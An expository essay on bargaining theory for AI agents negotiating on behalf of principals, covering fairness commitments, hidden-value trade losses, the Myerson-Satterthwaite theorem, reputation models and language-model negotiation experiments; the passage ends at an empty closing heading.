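Two agents with complicated ideas of fairness might have no outcome that both can accept. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that formalizes Yudkowsky's idea, gives conditions under which such an outcome always exists.

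Each player has a fair set, which contains all the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The name is slightly misleading, since the set may include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The main condition is that whatever the other players do, a player must have at least one response that leaves it unexploited. Any mixture of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable, and the acceptable responses must not change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly.

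The proof combines these responses into one rule that maps each combination of actions to the combinations the players could acceptably choose in reply. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one combination is an acceptable reply to itself, so no player in it considers itself exploited. The players then choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those they all accept, though the game may have other outcomes that are much better for all of them.

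In one of the post's examples, two players each choose a probability of cooperating. Cooperation costs a player 1 unit and gives the other 2, so both get 1 if they always cooperate and 0 if they never do. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to get 0.1 units less than 0.8.

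The two players are in the same position, so both get the same utility, *u*, in the best outcome they can both accept:

*u* = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*)

The solution is about 0.77, so each player ends up with 23% less than an equal split would have given it, although each wanted 10% more. The penalty accounts for only about 3 points of this loss. The other 20 come from the claims, because in this game a player that takes an extra 0.1 reduces the other's payoff by 0.2. If both players thought they should cooperate only 70% of the time, by the same calculation they would get 0.3 each.

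The guarantee fails if a player demands too much. Suppose a player thinks it should cooperate only half the time, which would give it 1.5 and the other player nothing. With the same penalty, it would consider itself exploited even if neither side ever cooperated, so it would have no acceptable response to a player that never cooperates.

The guarantee also doesn't protect a pushover. In another example, the pushover considers any outcome fair in which it cooperates, while the other player objects only to getting less than the pushover. Both then accept anything from a gain of 1 each to a loss of 1 for the pushover and a gain of 2 for the other player. Every outcome in that range is Pareto optimal, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

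### Learning agents with different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested how agents bargain when different people have trained them separately. The agents were simple, trained from scratch on small games, and knew each other's payoffs.

In one of the two bargaining games, the agents repeatedly choose between two options, B and S. If both choose B, one agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, they get nothing. An agent could reasonably prefer B because it maximises the total payoff, or S because it maximises the worse-off agent's payoff. Using one coin toss to choose for both agents would give them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, as in Nash's solution.

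The other game is played on a grid with coins. Both agents must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it. Cooperating every time produces the largest total payoff but benefits one agent more. Each agent can also collect some coins alone, and under a principle that gives weight to equality, the worse-off agent may sometimes do so.

The researchers used two training methods. The first, called LOLA, makes each agent consider how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. The second, a form of tit-for-tat, trains an agent to cooperate in whatever way maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and trains a separate punishment policy that the agent switches to when it detects cheating. The researchers then compared how agents played with the partners they trained with (self-play) and with agents trained separately (cross-play).

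In two comparison games with one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents generally still cooperated in cross-play. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse in cross-play if they had the same measure of welfare and much worse if they had different ones. Even without being given a measure of welfare, LOLA agents settled on different outcomes in different training runs, so they failed in cross-play. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

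Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable measures instead of one. When an agent detected that its counterpart was following a different measure, it picked again at random from its own set, and it punished only behaviour it still classed as cheating. Coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no measure in common. But a flexible agent that met an inflexible one always ended up following the inflexible agent's measure. The researchers call this a trade-off between robustness and exploitability.

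Because of this trade-off, the principals also face a bargaining problem. Suppose each can send either a rigid agent, which insists on the option its principal prefers, or a flexible one, and that two flexible agents choose each option half the time. In the game with B and S, the average payoffs per round would be as follows.

| | B's supporter is rigid | B's supporter is flexible |
|---|---|---|
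| **S's supporter is rigid** | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| **S's supporter is flexible** | 4 and 1 | 3 and 1.5 |

(The payoff of B's supporter comes first.)

A principal should send a rigid agent if it expects to meet a flexible one, and a flexible agent if it expects to meet a rigid one. If neither principal knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each sends a rigid agent a third of the time. Both agents are then rigid in one pairing out of nine, and those pairs get nothing. This illustrative calculation is not in the paper, but it shows that flexible agents don't eliminate breakdown if principals can choose rigid ones.

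### When both sides commit

Economists call a game with this structure Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Commitment is valuable in Chicken because a driver who visibly can't swerve forces the other to swerve. Schelling recommended commitment as a bargaining tactic, but he also warned that it can cause a breakdown if one side commits to a position the other can't accept.

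*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes a race in which whoever commits first has the advantage. A responder could commit herself as Schelling's house buyer did, by promising a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts less than $99.99 out of $100. But the proposer could have made a similar promise earlier. If each commits before learning what the other has done, both can end up with nothing.

It can be rational to take this risk. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models two bargainers who try to commit to their demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. A simplified version shows why they might try. Suppose two sides are dividing $10 and will split it equally if neither is committed. Each can try to commit to a demand for $8, and each attempt has a 50% chance of holding. If only one commitment holds, that side gets $8 and the other gets $2.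 If both hold, the talks fail.

If its counterpart does not try to commit, an agent expects $6.50 by trying and $5 by staying flexible. If the counterpart does try, the agent expects $3.75 by trying and $3.50 by staying flexible. It should therefore try in either case. When both sides reason this way, a quarter of the negotiations fail and each side expects $3.75, instead of the $5 each would get if neither tried. With these payoffs, trying is better whatever the counterpart does, as long as each attempt has less than a 60% chance of holding. Above that, an agent that expects its counterpart to try should stay flexible, and the game becomes Chicken.

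Two sides that can keep talking may instead burn the surplus through delay. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) suppose that each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type that never changes its demand. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be stubborn and hope that the other concedes first. The longer it waits, the more plausible the pretence becomes, but both sides lose from the delay.

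Suppose two equally patient sides, equally likely to be stubborn, each demand $6 out of $10. Conceding at once would give either side $4. In equilibrium, each side concedes at a random time, just often enough that the other gains nothing on average by waiting. A bargainer who isn't stubborn therefore expects $4, and delay consumes about $2 of the $10. If both had demanded $9, each would expect $1 and delay would consume about $8. In this symmetrical case, delay burns roughly the amount by which the two demands exceed the sum available.

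A bargainer can do better by demanding less. If one side demands $5 and the other demands $6, the side demanding $6 loses more by waiting than the other side does, because it could have $5 immediately. With a 1% chance that each side is stubborn, the model implies that the side demanding $6 gives in at the start about 60% of the time. The side demanding $5 then expects about $4.60, compared with the $4 it would expect if it also demanded $6, and its counterpart expects $5. The loss from delay falls from about 20% to about 4%. As stubborn types become rarer, the side with the larger demand gives in at the start more often. When bargainers can choose among many possible demands, Abreu and Gul find that delay almost disappears as stubborn types become very rare.

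An agent that stands firm on a fair demand should therefore burn much less than one that stands firm on a greedy demand. But the model relies on both sides having correct beliefs about how common stubbornness is. If a company deploys thousands of rigid agents, stubborn types become common, and two truly stubborn agents never agree.

### Could the proposer commit instead?

The case for refusing unfair offers has so far assumed that the responder chooses a policy and the proposer adapts to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a 2023 forum post, objects that a proposer can reason the same way. A responder commits to refusing low offers to make the proposer adapt, and it deliberately ignores the proposer's policy because adapting to it would leave the responder exploitable. The proposer can likewise commit to making low offers and ignore the responder's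 policy, hoping the responder will adapt. If both do this, they are back in a game of Chicken.

The acceptance curve holds a proposer's expected gain from offering $1 out of $10 to $4.97, whether or not the proposer can change its offer. A proposer that understood this would not commit to offering $1 to a responder it knew used this curve. But it may have to choose its policy before it knows which responder it will meet, and then believing that some responders accept low offers more often is enough reason to commit.

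Suppose a share *g* of responders accept anything and the rest follow the curve. A proposer that has committed to offering $1 expects

*g* × $9 + (1 − *g*) × $4.97

This is more than $5 if *g* is above about 0.7%. Even one pushover in a hundred is enough to make the commitment profitable on average, because the curve's penalty is so small. To make it unprofitable again, the firm responders would have to accept with a probability below

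(*F / k* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

where *F* is the proposer's fair share and *k* is what it tries to keep, as before. If a tenth of responders are pushovers, the firm ones can accept $1 at most 51% of the time instead of 56%. If three tenths are, the limit falls to 37%. Once more than five ninths are pushovers, the firm responders can't make a $1 offer unprofitable even by always refusing it. A proposer that can tell pushovers from firm responders before making its offer would have no reason to lowball the firm ones, so an agent gains by proving its policy early.

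Another reply is that sufficiently capable agents will all work out the same fair policy. The post from 2023 gives several reasons to doubt this. Agents may face important negotiations before they are capable enough to find that policy. Even if they share a theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other. There may also be no single best policy, because a bargaining policy's success depends on the counterparts it meets, and agents with different histories will have met different ones.

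A related problem with Yudkowsky's fallback deals is that a counterpart may refuse to use them. Suppose the counterpart is confident that an agent will back down if the only alternative is a damaging conflict. With fallback deals, the agent has less to fear from a disagreement and may demand more, so the counterpart may prefer to keep conflict as the only alternative. The agent could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the counterpart had refused, which is harder than proving what it will do now.

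The post accepts that greedy commitments will probably not be the norm, since they are riskier than fair ones because fewer counterparts will agree to them. Its author expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but objects to treating this as guaranteed. Uncertainty is also the main cause of conflict in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, where agents commit at different times, learn about each other's commitments with a delay and may have badly wrong beliefs about what the other will do. Agents can make incompatible demands there even though the model leaves out bluffing and private information.

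That model also allows commitments more flexible than a fixed number. In one of its examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the counterpart would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. An agent might also commit early to a general principle, such as treating both sides impartially, and put off the details until it knows more. It might cut itself off from news of the counterpart's commitments, so that the counterpart gains nothing by committing first. This is risky, because the counterpart may do the same.

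### Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

Yudkowsky's principle implies that an agent should not give in to blackmail. But a responder that refuses $4 out of $10 gives up $4 to cost the proposer $6, and it adopts that policy only to influence what proposers offer. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post called the penalty for unfairness "pure blackmail", though a harmless kind, since complying leaves the other side no worse off than under Armstrong's rule. Users of the forum LessWrong were still debating in July 2026 whether refusing unfair offers is a threat. If a proposer ignores all threats and considers the responder's policy one, it might ignore that policy too.

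One way to distinguish extortion from bargaining is to ask whether carrying out the threat would leave the target worse off than if the two sides had never met. By this test, threatening to burn down a shop unless the owner pays is extortion. Refusing an offer is bargaining, because the proposer just gets its disagreement payoff. But a proposer that says "take $1 or nothing" is also bargaining, and so is a responder that insists on $9, so the test doesn't determine which of them should give way.

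A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* thinks that if a responder publishes a rule designed to get more than half, an ideal proposer should treat the rule as a threat and choose its offers so that the responder expects less than $5. A rule that asks for exactly half would not provoke this. But a proposer that sincerely considers 60% its fair share could use the same reasoning to call a demand for half a threat. Whether a refusal counts as a threat then depends on which split is fair, and the two sides disagree about that.

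Even if an agent applies the acceptance curve both when it answers offers and when it makes them, honest disagreement about what is fair still burns surplus. If a proposer sincerely considers $6 out of $10 its fair share and asks for it, a responder that considers $5 fair will refuse about one in six of those offers.

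## How much disagreement pays when the counterpart's value is hidden?

An agent can have good reason to risk losing deals even when nobody is trying to exploit it and nobody cares about fairness. If it doesn't know how much a deal is worth to its counterpart, it has to choose between terms that almost everyone would accept and terms that are better for itself but that some will refuse. The deals it loses this way don't deter anyone, unlike the refusals in the acceptance curve.

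### One price for an unknown buyer

Suppose a seller's agent has an item that is worth nothing to its principal. The buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the agent can name one final price. At $20, it sells 80% of the time and gains $16 on average. At $50, it sells half the time and gains $25 on average. $50 is the best price because, in units of $100, the average gain from a price *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5.

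Nearly every buyer could have gained from some deal, so half of the worthwhile deals fail. Because these are the less valuable half, their failure loses only a quarter of the available surplus, or $12.50 of an average $50 per buyer. On average, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains the remaining $12.50.

The seller would happily take $30 from a buyer who values the item at $30. But if the agent offered that buyer a special price, a buyer who would pay $80 would ask for it too. (When a seller learns from past sales, buyers may also hide their value by turning down prices they could afford.)

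The same reasoning gives a general condition for the best price. Let *c* be the seller's disagreement payoff, *F*(*p*) the share of buyers whose value is below *p*, and *f*(*p*) the density of buyers at *p*. A slightly higher price brings in a little more from each of the 1 − *F*(*p*) buyers who still buy, but the seller loses its whole gain, *p* − *c*, on the buyers who drop out. At the best price the two effects cancel out:

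*p* − *c* = (1 − *F*(*p*)) / *f*(*p*)

If values are uniform between 0 and 1, this gives *p* = (1 + *c*) / 2. For the car worth $5,000 to its owner, with buyers' values spread evenly between $5,000 and $8,000, the best final price is $6,500, which matches the fair price in the earlier example only by coincidence. If a dealer has already offered $6,000, the best price rises to $7,000.

Sometimes the agent should not risk losing any deals. If all buyers value the car at between $7,000 and $8,000, raising the price above $7,000 loses more from buyers who drop out than it gains from the rest, so the agent should charge $7,000 and sell every time. The agent should risk losing deals only if its uncertainty about buyers' values is large compared with the seller's gain from a price every buyer would accept.

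### When neither side knows the other's value

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple procedure for a buyer and a seller who don't know each other's values. Each submits a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, there is no deal.

Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, whatever the other's is. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus $25, and the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus $8.33. A seller with a value of $20 then asks for $38.33, a buyer with a value of $80 bids $61.67, and they trade at $50. If their values are $40 and $60, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer bids $48.33, so they fail to trade and lose a surplus of $20.

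The buyer with a value of $80 has no reason to bid more. Bidding a dollar more would win additional deals worth about $18.33 each to her, but it would also add 50 cents to the price of every deal she would have made anyway. Sellers' asks are spread evenly between $25 and $91.67, so she would have made about 36.67 deals anyway for each one she adds. Paying 50 cents more on each of those would cost her about $18.33, which cancels the gain.

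When both sides bid this way, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but only about 16% of the surplus is lost, because the failed deals would have produced an average surplus of $12, compared with $50 for the completed ones.

If the two sides see each other's prices afterwards, they can work out each other's values and tell whether they have just walked away from a gain. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, calculate that they lose a gain this way in 7 out of every 32 negotiations, where the 32 include those with nothing to gain. If the two sides expected to reopen the talks, they would have reason to submit different prices in the first place, so the equilibrium requires both to commit to walking away.

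### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better procedure might rescue some failed deals, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can rescue all of them under the following conditions:

- One seller and one buyer bargain over a single indivisible item, and each knows only its own value.
- The two values are independent. Each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
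- Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Either side can decline to take part if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the sale happens exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The theorem covers haggling, auctions and even procedures nobody has invented yet, because a mediator who asks both sides for their values can reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure without giving either side a reason to lie. So it is enough to show that no such mediator can complete every worthwhile deal.

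Suppose a mediator charges the buyer the seller's reported value and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither side can improve its price by lying, so both report honestly and every worthwhile deal happens. But if the seller's value is $20 and the buyer's is $80, the buyer pays $20 and the seller receives $80. The mediator keeps both sides honest by giving each of them the full $60 surplus. Since the trade creates only $60 in total, somebody else has to provide the other $60.

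If the mediator charged entry fees to recover the money, a seller whose value is close to $100 would refuse to pay because it expects to gain almost nothing. In the example with values from $0 to $100, completing every worthwhile deal requires an average subsidy of $16.67 per pair, equal to the average surplus.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, in this example, no unsubsidised procedure produces a larger average surplus than the equilibrium with sealed prices, so a loss of about 16% is unavoidable. The loss can be larger for other distributions of values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best unsubsidised procedure always preserves at least half of the possible surplus, and that for some distributions it preserves barely more than half.

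### What the theorem implies for AI agents

The theorem assumes that both sides are perfectly rational, so making agents more intelligent will not eliminate the loss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses it to explain why AI agents with private information may fail to agree. A principal whose agent loses a worthwhile deal therefore can't conclude that the agent made a mistake.

But the conditions don't always hold. If the seller's value is never above $50 and the buyer's is never below $60, a fixed price of $55 completes every deal. Efficient trade may also be possible if the two values are correlated, as they probably are when both sides can look up the same market price. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that enough risk aversion can make it possible too. A company's agent that makes thousands of small deals should be closer to risk-neutral than someone selling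 a house, so the theorem may fit the agent better.

Competition also shrinks the loss from hidden values. Ausubel and colleagues describe a market in which equal numbers of buyers and sellers trade at a single price that balances supply and demand. The loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of traders, so with ten times as many traders, it is about a hundredth as large.

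Hidden quality can be much worse for trade than hidden tastes. Suppose a seller's value for a used car depends on its quality and is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. The buyer can't observe the quality but would value any car at 1.5 times the seller's value, so every sale would be worthwhile. But at a price of $6,000, only sellers who value their cars at less than $6,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $3,000 to the sellers and $4,500 to the buyer, who would lose $1,500 on average. The buyer would also lose on average at any other price, and no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can produce any trade.

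The theorem also doesn't predict how often real agents will agree. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra negotiate without knowing each other's values. They traded about 92% of the time, which the paper compared with a theoretical upper bound of about 74%. That bound applied to the most difficult distributions, so agents could exceed it on easier ones. Agents can also beat the best equilibrium if they bargain less hard than they could. That increases the joint surplus, but a principal may have done better with an agent that lost more deals.

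### A seller who cannot stop making offers

When an agent charges $50 for the item that is worth nothing to its principal, it has to let half of the buyers leave. But once a buyer has refused $50, the agent has an incentive to offer a lower price. Buyers who foresee this will refuse $50 even if the item is worth $70 to them.

Suppose the agent can make two offers, and waiting for the second reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides. The agent's best opening price is about $46.50. Buyers who value the item at more than about $84.60 accept, and the rest wait for the price to fall to $42.30. The agent gains about $23.30 on average, compared with $25 from a single final price, so being able to make a second offer leaves it worse off.

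More offers make this worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) computes the equilibrium with 200 offers when each wait costs 1%. The seller opens at $11.50 and gains only $5.80 on average.

Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a seller of durable goods that can't commit to future prices loses its pricing power if it can change its price often enough. The price then falls almost immediately to the lowest buyer's value or the seller's cost, whichever is higher. Economists have since proved this claim, known as the Coase conjecture, for equilibria in which a buyer's decision to accept depends only on the current price. In the example with values from $0 to $100 and an interest rate of 10% a year, Ausubel and colleagues calculate that the seller opens at $4.20 if it can make an offer every week and at $1.63 if it can make one every day. Its average gain is half the opening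 price. A program that can change its price every second would be in an even weaker position unless something stopped it from changing the price that often.

This weakness increases the buyer and seller's combined gain, because almost every worthwhile deal happens with little delay. Only the seller's principal is worse off. The principal could recover the $25 by using an agent that buyers believe cannot lower its price.

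A seller may also be able to rely on its reputation. If some buyers' values are close to the seller's cost, there are equilibria in which the seller lowers its price very slowly, because buyers would take a faster cut as a sign that the price was about to collapse. Ausubel and colleagues show that the seller can then gain almost as much as it would with full commitment. This does not work if even the lowest buyer's value is clearly above the seller's cost, because the price must then fall quickly to that value.

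A seller can also avoid this problem by selling many goods to the same buyer as a bundle. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers a buyer whose value for each good is independent of the others. The seller can predict the total value quite accurately even though it can't predict the value of any one good, so it can offer everything at a single price close to that total. With enough goods relative to the buyer's patience, the seller captures nearly the whole surplus without being able to commit to future prices. If the two negotiate over each good separately and neither lets one negotiation affect another, a patient buyer pays little more than the lowest possible value for each good.

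### The best rate for the principal and for both sides

When only the buyer's value is hidden, the two sides' combined gain is largest if the seller charges its own cost, but the seller then gains nothing. The table shows this trade-off for the item that is worth nothing to the seller.

| Final price | Disagreement rate | Surplus loss | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
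| $0 | 0% | 0% | $0 | $50.00 |
| $25 | 25% | 6% | $18.75 | $28.13 |
| $40 | 40% | 16% | $24.00 | $18.00 |
| $50 | 50% | 25% | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| $60 | 60% | 36% | $24.00 | $8.00 |

The seller's gain changes little near the best price. Charging $40 instead of $50 costs the seller $1 on average and gives the buyer an extra $5.50. Even a small benefit from satisfied buyers, such as repeat business, would justify the lower price. Charging $60 also costs the seller $1, but it burns more than twice as much surplus as charging $40. So an agent that isn't sure of the best price should probably price toward the low end of its estimates.

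When both values are hidden, some worthwhile deals fail even under the procedure that is best for the two sides together. The next table compares that procedure with two others, again with values spread evenly from $0 to $100. In the second row, the seller names one final price, halfway between its own value and $100. In the third, the two sides can trade only through a platform that maximises its own profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that such a platform allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $50.

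| Procedure | Disagreement rate | Surplus loss | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed prices | 44% | 16% | $7.03 | $7.03 |
| Seller's final price | 50% | 25% | $8.33 | $4.17 |
| Profit-seeking platform | 75% | 50% | $2.08 | $2.08 |

(The averages include pairs that had nothing to gain. The platform keeps another $4.17 per pair.)

A seller that can impose a final price gains $1.30 more than it would with sealed prices, while the buyer loses $2.86. The disagreement rate that is best for the principal is only about six percentage points higher than the rate that is best for both sides, but the surplus loss is more than 50% larger.

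### How better information changes the answer

If the seller's agent learns exactly what the buyer would pay, it can charge just below that amount and never lose a deal. A disagreement rate of zero is then best both for the principal and for the two sides together, but the buyer gains almost nothing.

Less precise information can help both sides. Suppose the agent learns only whether the buyer values the item above or below $50. It should charge $50 if the value is above and $25 if it is below. The disagreement rate then falls from 50% to 25%, and the surplus loss falls from 25% to 6%. The agent's average gain rises from $25 to $31.25, and the buyer's rises from $12.50 to $15.63.

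But better information can also make an agent lose more deals. Suppose 30% of buyers value the item at $100 and the rest value it at $40. The agent should charge everyone $40, because a price of $100 would bring in only $30 on average. Now suppose the agent gets data that splits the buyers into two equal groups. In the first, 60% value the item at $100, and in the second, everyone values it at $40. The agent should now charge the first group $100 and the second $40, although 40% of the first group will refuse. The seller's average gain rises from $40 to $50, while the buyers' average gain falls from $18 to zero. The disagreement rate that is best for the principal rises from zero to 20%, although the rate that is best for both sides together is still zero.

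Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Should Know What?* that giving language models more information had mixed effects on their bargaining. Two copies of a model haggled over one item, knowing either both sides' exact values or only that a worthwhile price existed. In four-message negotiations, knowing the exact values raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%. But it also made the agreements much less equal, with the average balance score falling from that of a 70–30 split to roughly that of a 94–6 split.

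Knowing exact values reduced surplus more in auctions where three buyers and three sellers submitted sealed prices. When copies of Claude Opus 5.5 knew only how the traders' values and costs ranked, they realised about 95% of the possible surplus. When they knew the exact figures, sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and the share fell to 64%.

The effect of information also depends on who receives it. In another of the experiments, two agents traded several units of two goods. Four models produced more joint surplus when the negotiators knew only how the other side ranked the goods than when they knew its exact values. A third copy of the model then proposed trades to maximise the joint surplus, and both agents had to accept them. This mediator did best when it knew the exact values, and came close to the maximum.

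## How does the answer change when one policy meets thousands of counterparts?

Suppose a counterpart makes a final offer of $3 out of $10 to an agent whose fair share is $5. Refusing costs the principal $3. But if later counterparts learn that the agent accepts such offers, those who would have offered $5 will offer $3, and the principal will lose $2 on each of those deals. Refusing therefore leaves the principal better off overall if it keeps at least two later offers at $5.

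Refusing an unfair offer *y* when the fair share is *A* breaks even after *y* / (*A* − *y*) later deals. If the fair share is $5, one later deal more than repays refusing $1, but it takes four to repay refusing $4 and 49 to repay refusing $4.90.

These numbers go up if few counterparts hear about the refusal. If only one in ten does, the agent needs 15 later deals to recover the $3 it refused. Someone who sells a car every five years will never make that many, but a company's agent may make them in a morning. The deals also have to be of similar size. If a counterpart offers the same agent $3,000 out of $10,000, the agent would need 1,500 later deals at $2 each to recover what it loses by refusing. A record of refusing low offers in small deals is therefore weak evidence that the agent will refuse one in a large deal.

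### The chain-store paradox

This arithmetic assumes that a refusal changes what later counterparts expect, but the economist Reinhard Selten gave a reason to doubt this. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) restates his argument, in which a chain store faces one potential rival in each of many towns. If the rival stays out, it gains nothing and the chain gains more than 1. If the rival enters and the chain shares the market, the rival gains *b*, which is between 0 and 1, and the chain gains nothing. If the chain starts a price war instead, the rival loses 1 − *b* and the chain loses 1. Entering is like making a low offer, and a price war is like refusing one, because it hurts both sides and is useful only if it influences later rivals.

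In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it would share the market with a rival that entered. The rival foresees this and enters. A price war in the second-last town can't change that, so the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights, however many towns there are. By this argument, an agent with 10,000 deals ahead of it should accept $1 in the first one.

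Kreps and Wilson reply that the argument works only if every rival is certain of the chain's payoffs. In their model, rivals see a small probability that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because sharing even one market would prove that it is ordinary, and all the remaining rivals would enter. With *n* towns left, a rival stays out if it thinks the probability that the chain enjoys price wars is above *b* to the power *n*. If *b* is one half, an initial probability of one in a thousand keeps rivals out until about the last ten towns.

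Such a small doubt is enough because price wars can quickly make rivals more suspicious that the chain enjoys them. With *b* at one half, entering is worthwhile only if the chance of a price war is at most 50%. A chain that enjoys price wars always fights, so whenever a rival has good reason to enter and meets a price war anyway, the probability that the chain enjoys them at least doubles. Ten doublings would raise a probability of one in a thousand above 1, which is impossible, so no more than about ten rivals can ever have good reason to enter, whether the chain has 20 towns or 20,000. If entering is more tempting, the suspicion grows more slowly. With *b* at 0.9, the limit is about 66 rivals.

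Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, get a similar result by assuming that rivals are unsure about something different. Rivals in their model suspect that the firm may follow a rule of always fighting, and some rivals could earn more elsewhere than others. If each could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would by sharing the market, a firm that always fights will face at most 4 challenges when rivals initially put the chance that it follows this rule at about one in a thousand, and at most 14 when they put it at one in a billion. If rivals also suspect that the firm may never fight, a rival with poor alternatives will probably test it early.

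Some rivals have such bad alternatives that they enter even when a price war is certain. Their equivalents in bargaining are counterparts who offer $3 whatever the agent's policy is. Milgrom and Roberts's condition for fighting implies that a very patient firm should fight if it loses less in total from fighting the rivals it can't deter than it gains from deterring the others. They also find that a reputation is worth more to a firm that can use it more often.

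The chain's advantage comes partly from meeting rivals who play only once. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival that can enter repeatedly and may itself enjoy price wars. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and they fight a war of attrition like the one in Abreu and Gul's model. An agent that sells to thousands of one-time customers should therefore find it easier to be firm than one that deals every day with the same agent from another company.

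### What later counterparts must be able to see

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) generalises the argument. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once and see all previous play. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the player always follows the rule it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, every equilibrium gives it at least about as much as that commitment would. Manea's lecture notes, *Reputation*, define the commitment payoff as the most the player can secure with one fixed action when opponents best respond and break ties against it.

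In an ultimatum game with whole-dollar offers, the responder's most profitable commitment is to refuse everything below $9. Reputation theory therefore supports a greedy policy as easily as a fair one, as long as counterparts think the greedy policy is possible. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could derive almost any outcome by choosing the players' initial doubts cleverly, and say that game theory doesn't help choose them. A company has to find out what its counterparts already believe about agents like its own.

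Fudenberg and Levine's result also needs changing when one side moves first, as a proposer does, because different rules can then produce the same record. Suppose every counterpart has offered $3 and the agent has refused every time. Nobody can tell from this record whether the agent would accept $5, and a counterpart who expects it to refuse $5 has no reason to offer that much. The agent can solve this problem by publishing its rule, if counterparts believe it.

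A random rule takes longer to prove than a fixed one. Under the acceptance curve from earlier, an agent refuses unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable, and it accepts $3 about 71% of the time. One refusal shows that the agent doesn't accept everything, but observers need to see about 100 final offers of $3 to tell a 71% acceptance rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence. Unlike a human seller, who usually makes too few deals, an agent that makes thousands can provide that many observations.

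*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) simulated bargaining with and without records of what responders had accepted. Each player had a fixed offer and a fixed minimum it would accept. Strategies that earned more spread more, with small random changes. Without records, the population ended up offering almost nothing and accepting almost anything, because refusing cost money and never improved later offers. With records, proposers sometimes learned which amounts a responder had accepted before, and then offered no more than the lowest. Fair offers evolved, even though no two players had to meet more than once.

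In a simpler version with only a high and a low offer, even a little information gave the fair strategy an advantage. But a population with enough greedy players could stay greedy until random disturbances shifted it. A company runs a similar process when it keeps whichever version of its agent earns the most. If it tests versions on counterparts who know nothing about the versions' past behavior, the version that accepts every offer will win.

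### What a concession reveals

How much an agent loses by conceding depends on how its counterpart uses what the concession reveals. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2024) studies a proposer and a responder who bargain over a new deal in every period. The proposer can try brinkmanship, meaning an offer so low that only a weak responder would accept it. Once a responder has accepted such an offer, the proposer knows the responder is weak and never makes a better one.

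In one of Hwang's numerical examples, a weak responder gains from any payment above 0, while the strongest type needs at least 3. The proposer is equally likely to be able to afford 4 or only 1, and each period counts for 65% as much as the one before. The weak responder will not reveal its type for less than about 2.79, because after that it will get 0 in every period. If each period counted for at least two thirds as much as the one before, no payment below 3 would be enough, and brinkmanship could not succeed. Even at 65%, only a proposer who likes risk will try it.

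Hwang's remedy is a threshold that rejects low offers before the responder sees them. The responder can drop the threshold but can't replace it, so counterparts have no reason to negotiate over it. A company could do this by filtering offers before they reach its language model. But the method has the same weakness as other commitments. If the responder in the example sets the threshold at 4, it takes the whole surplus from proposers who can pay that much but loses every worthwhile deal with those who can't.

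### When every counterpart meets a copy

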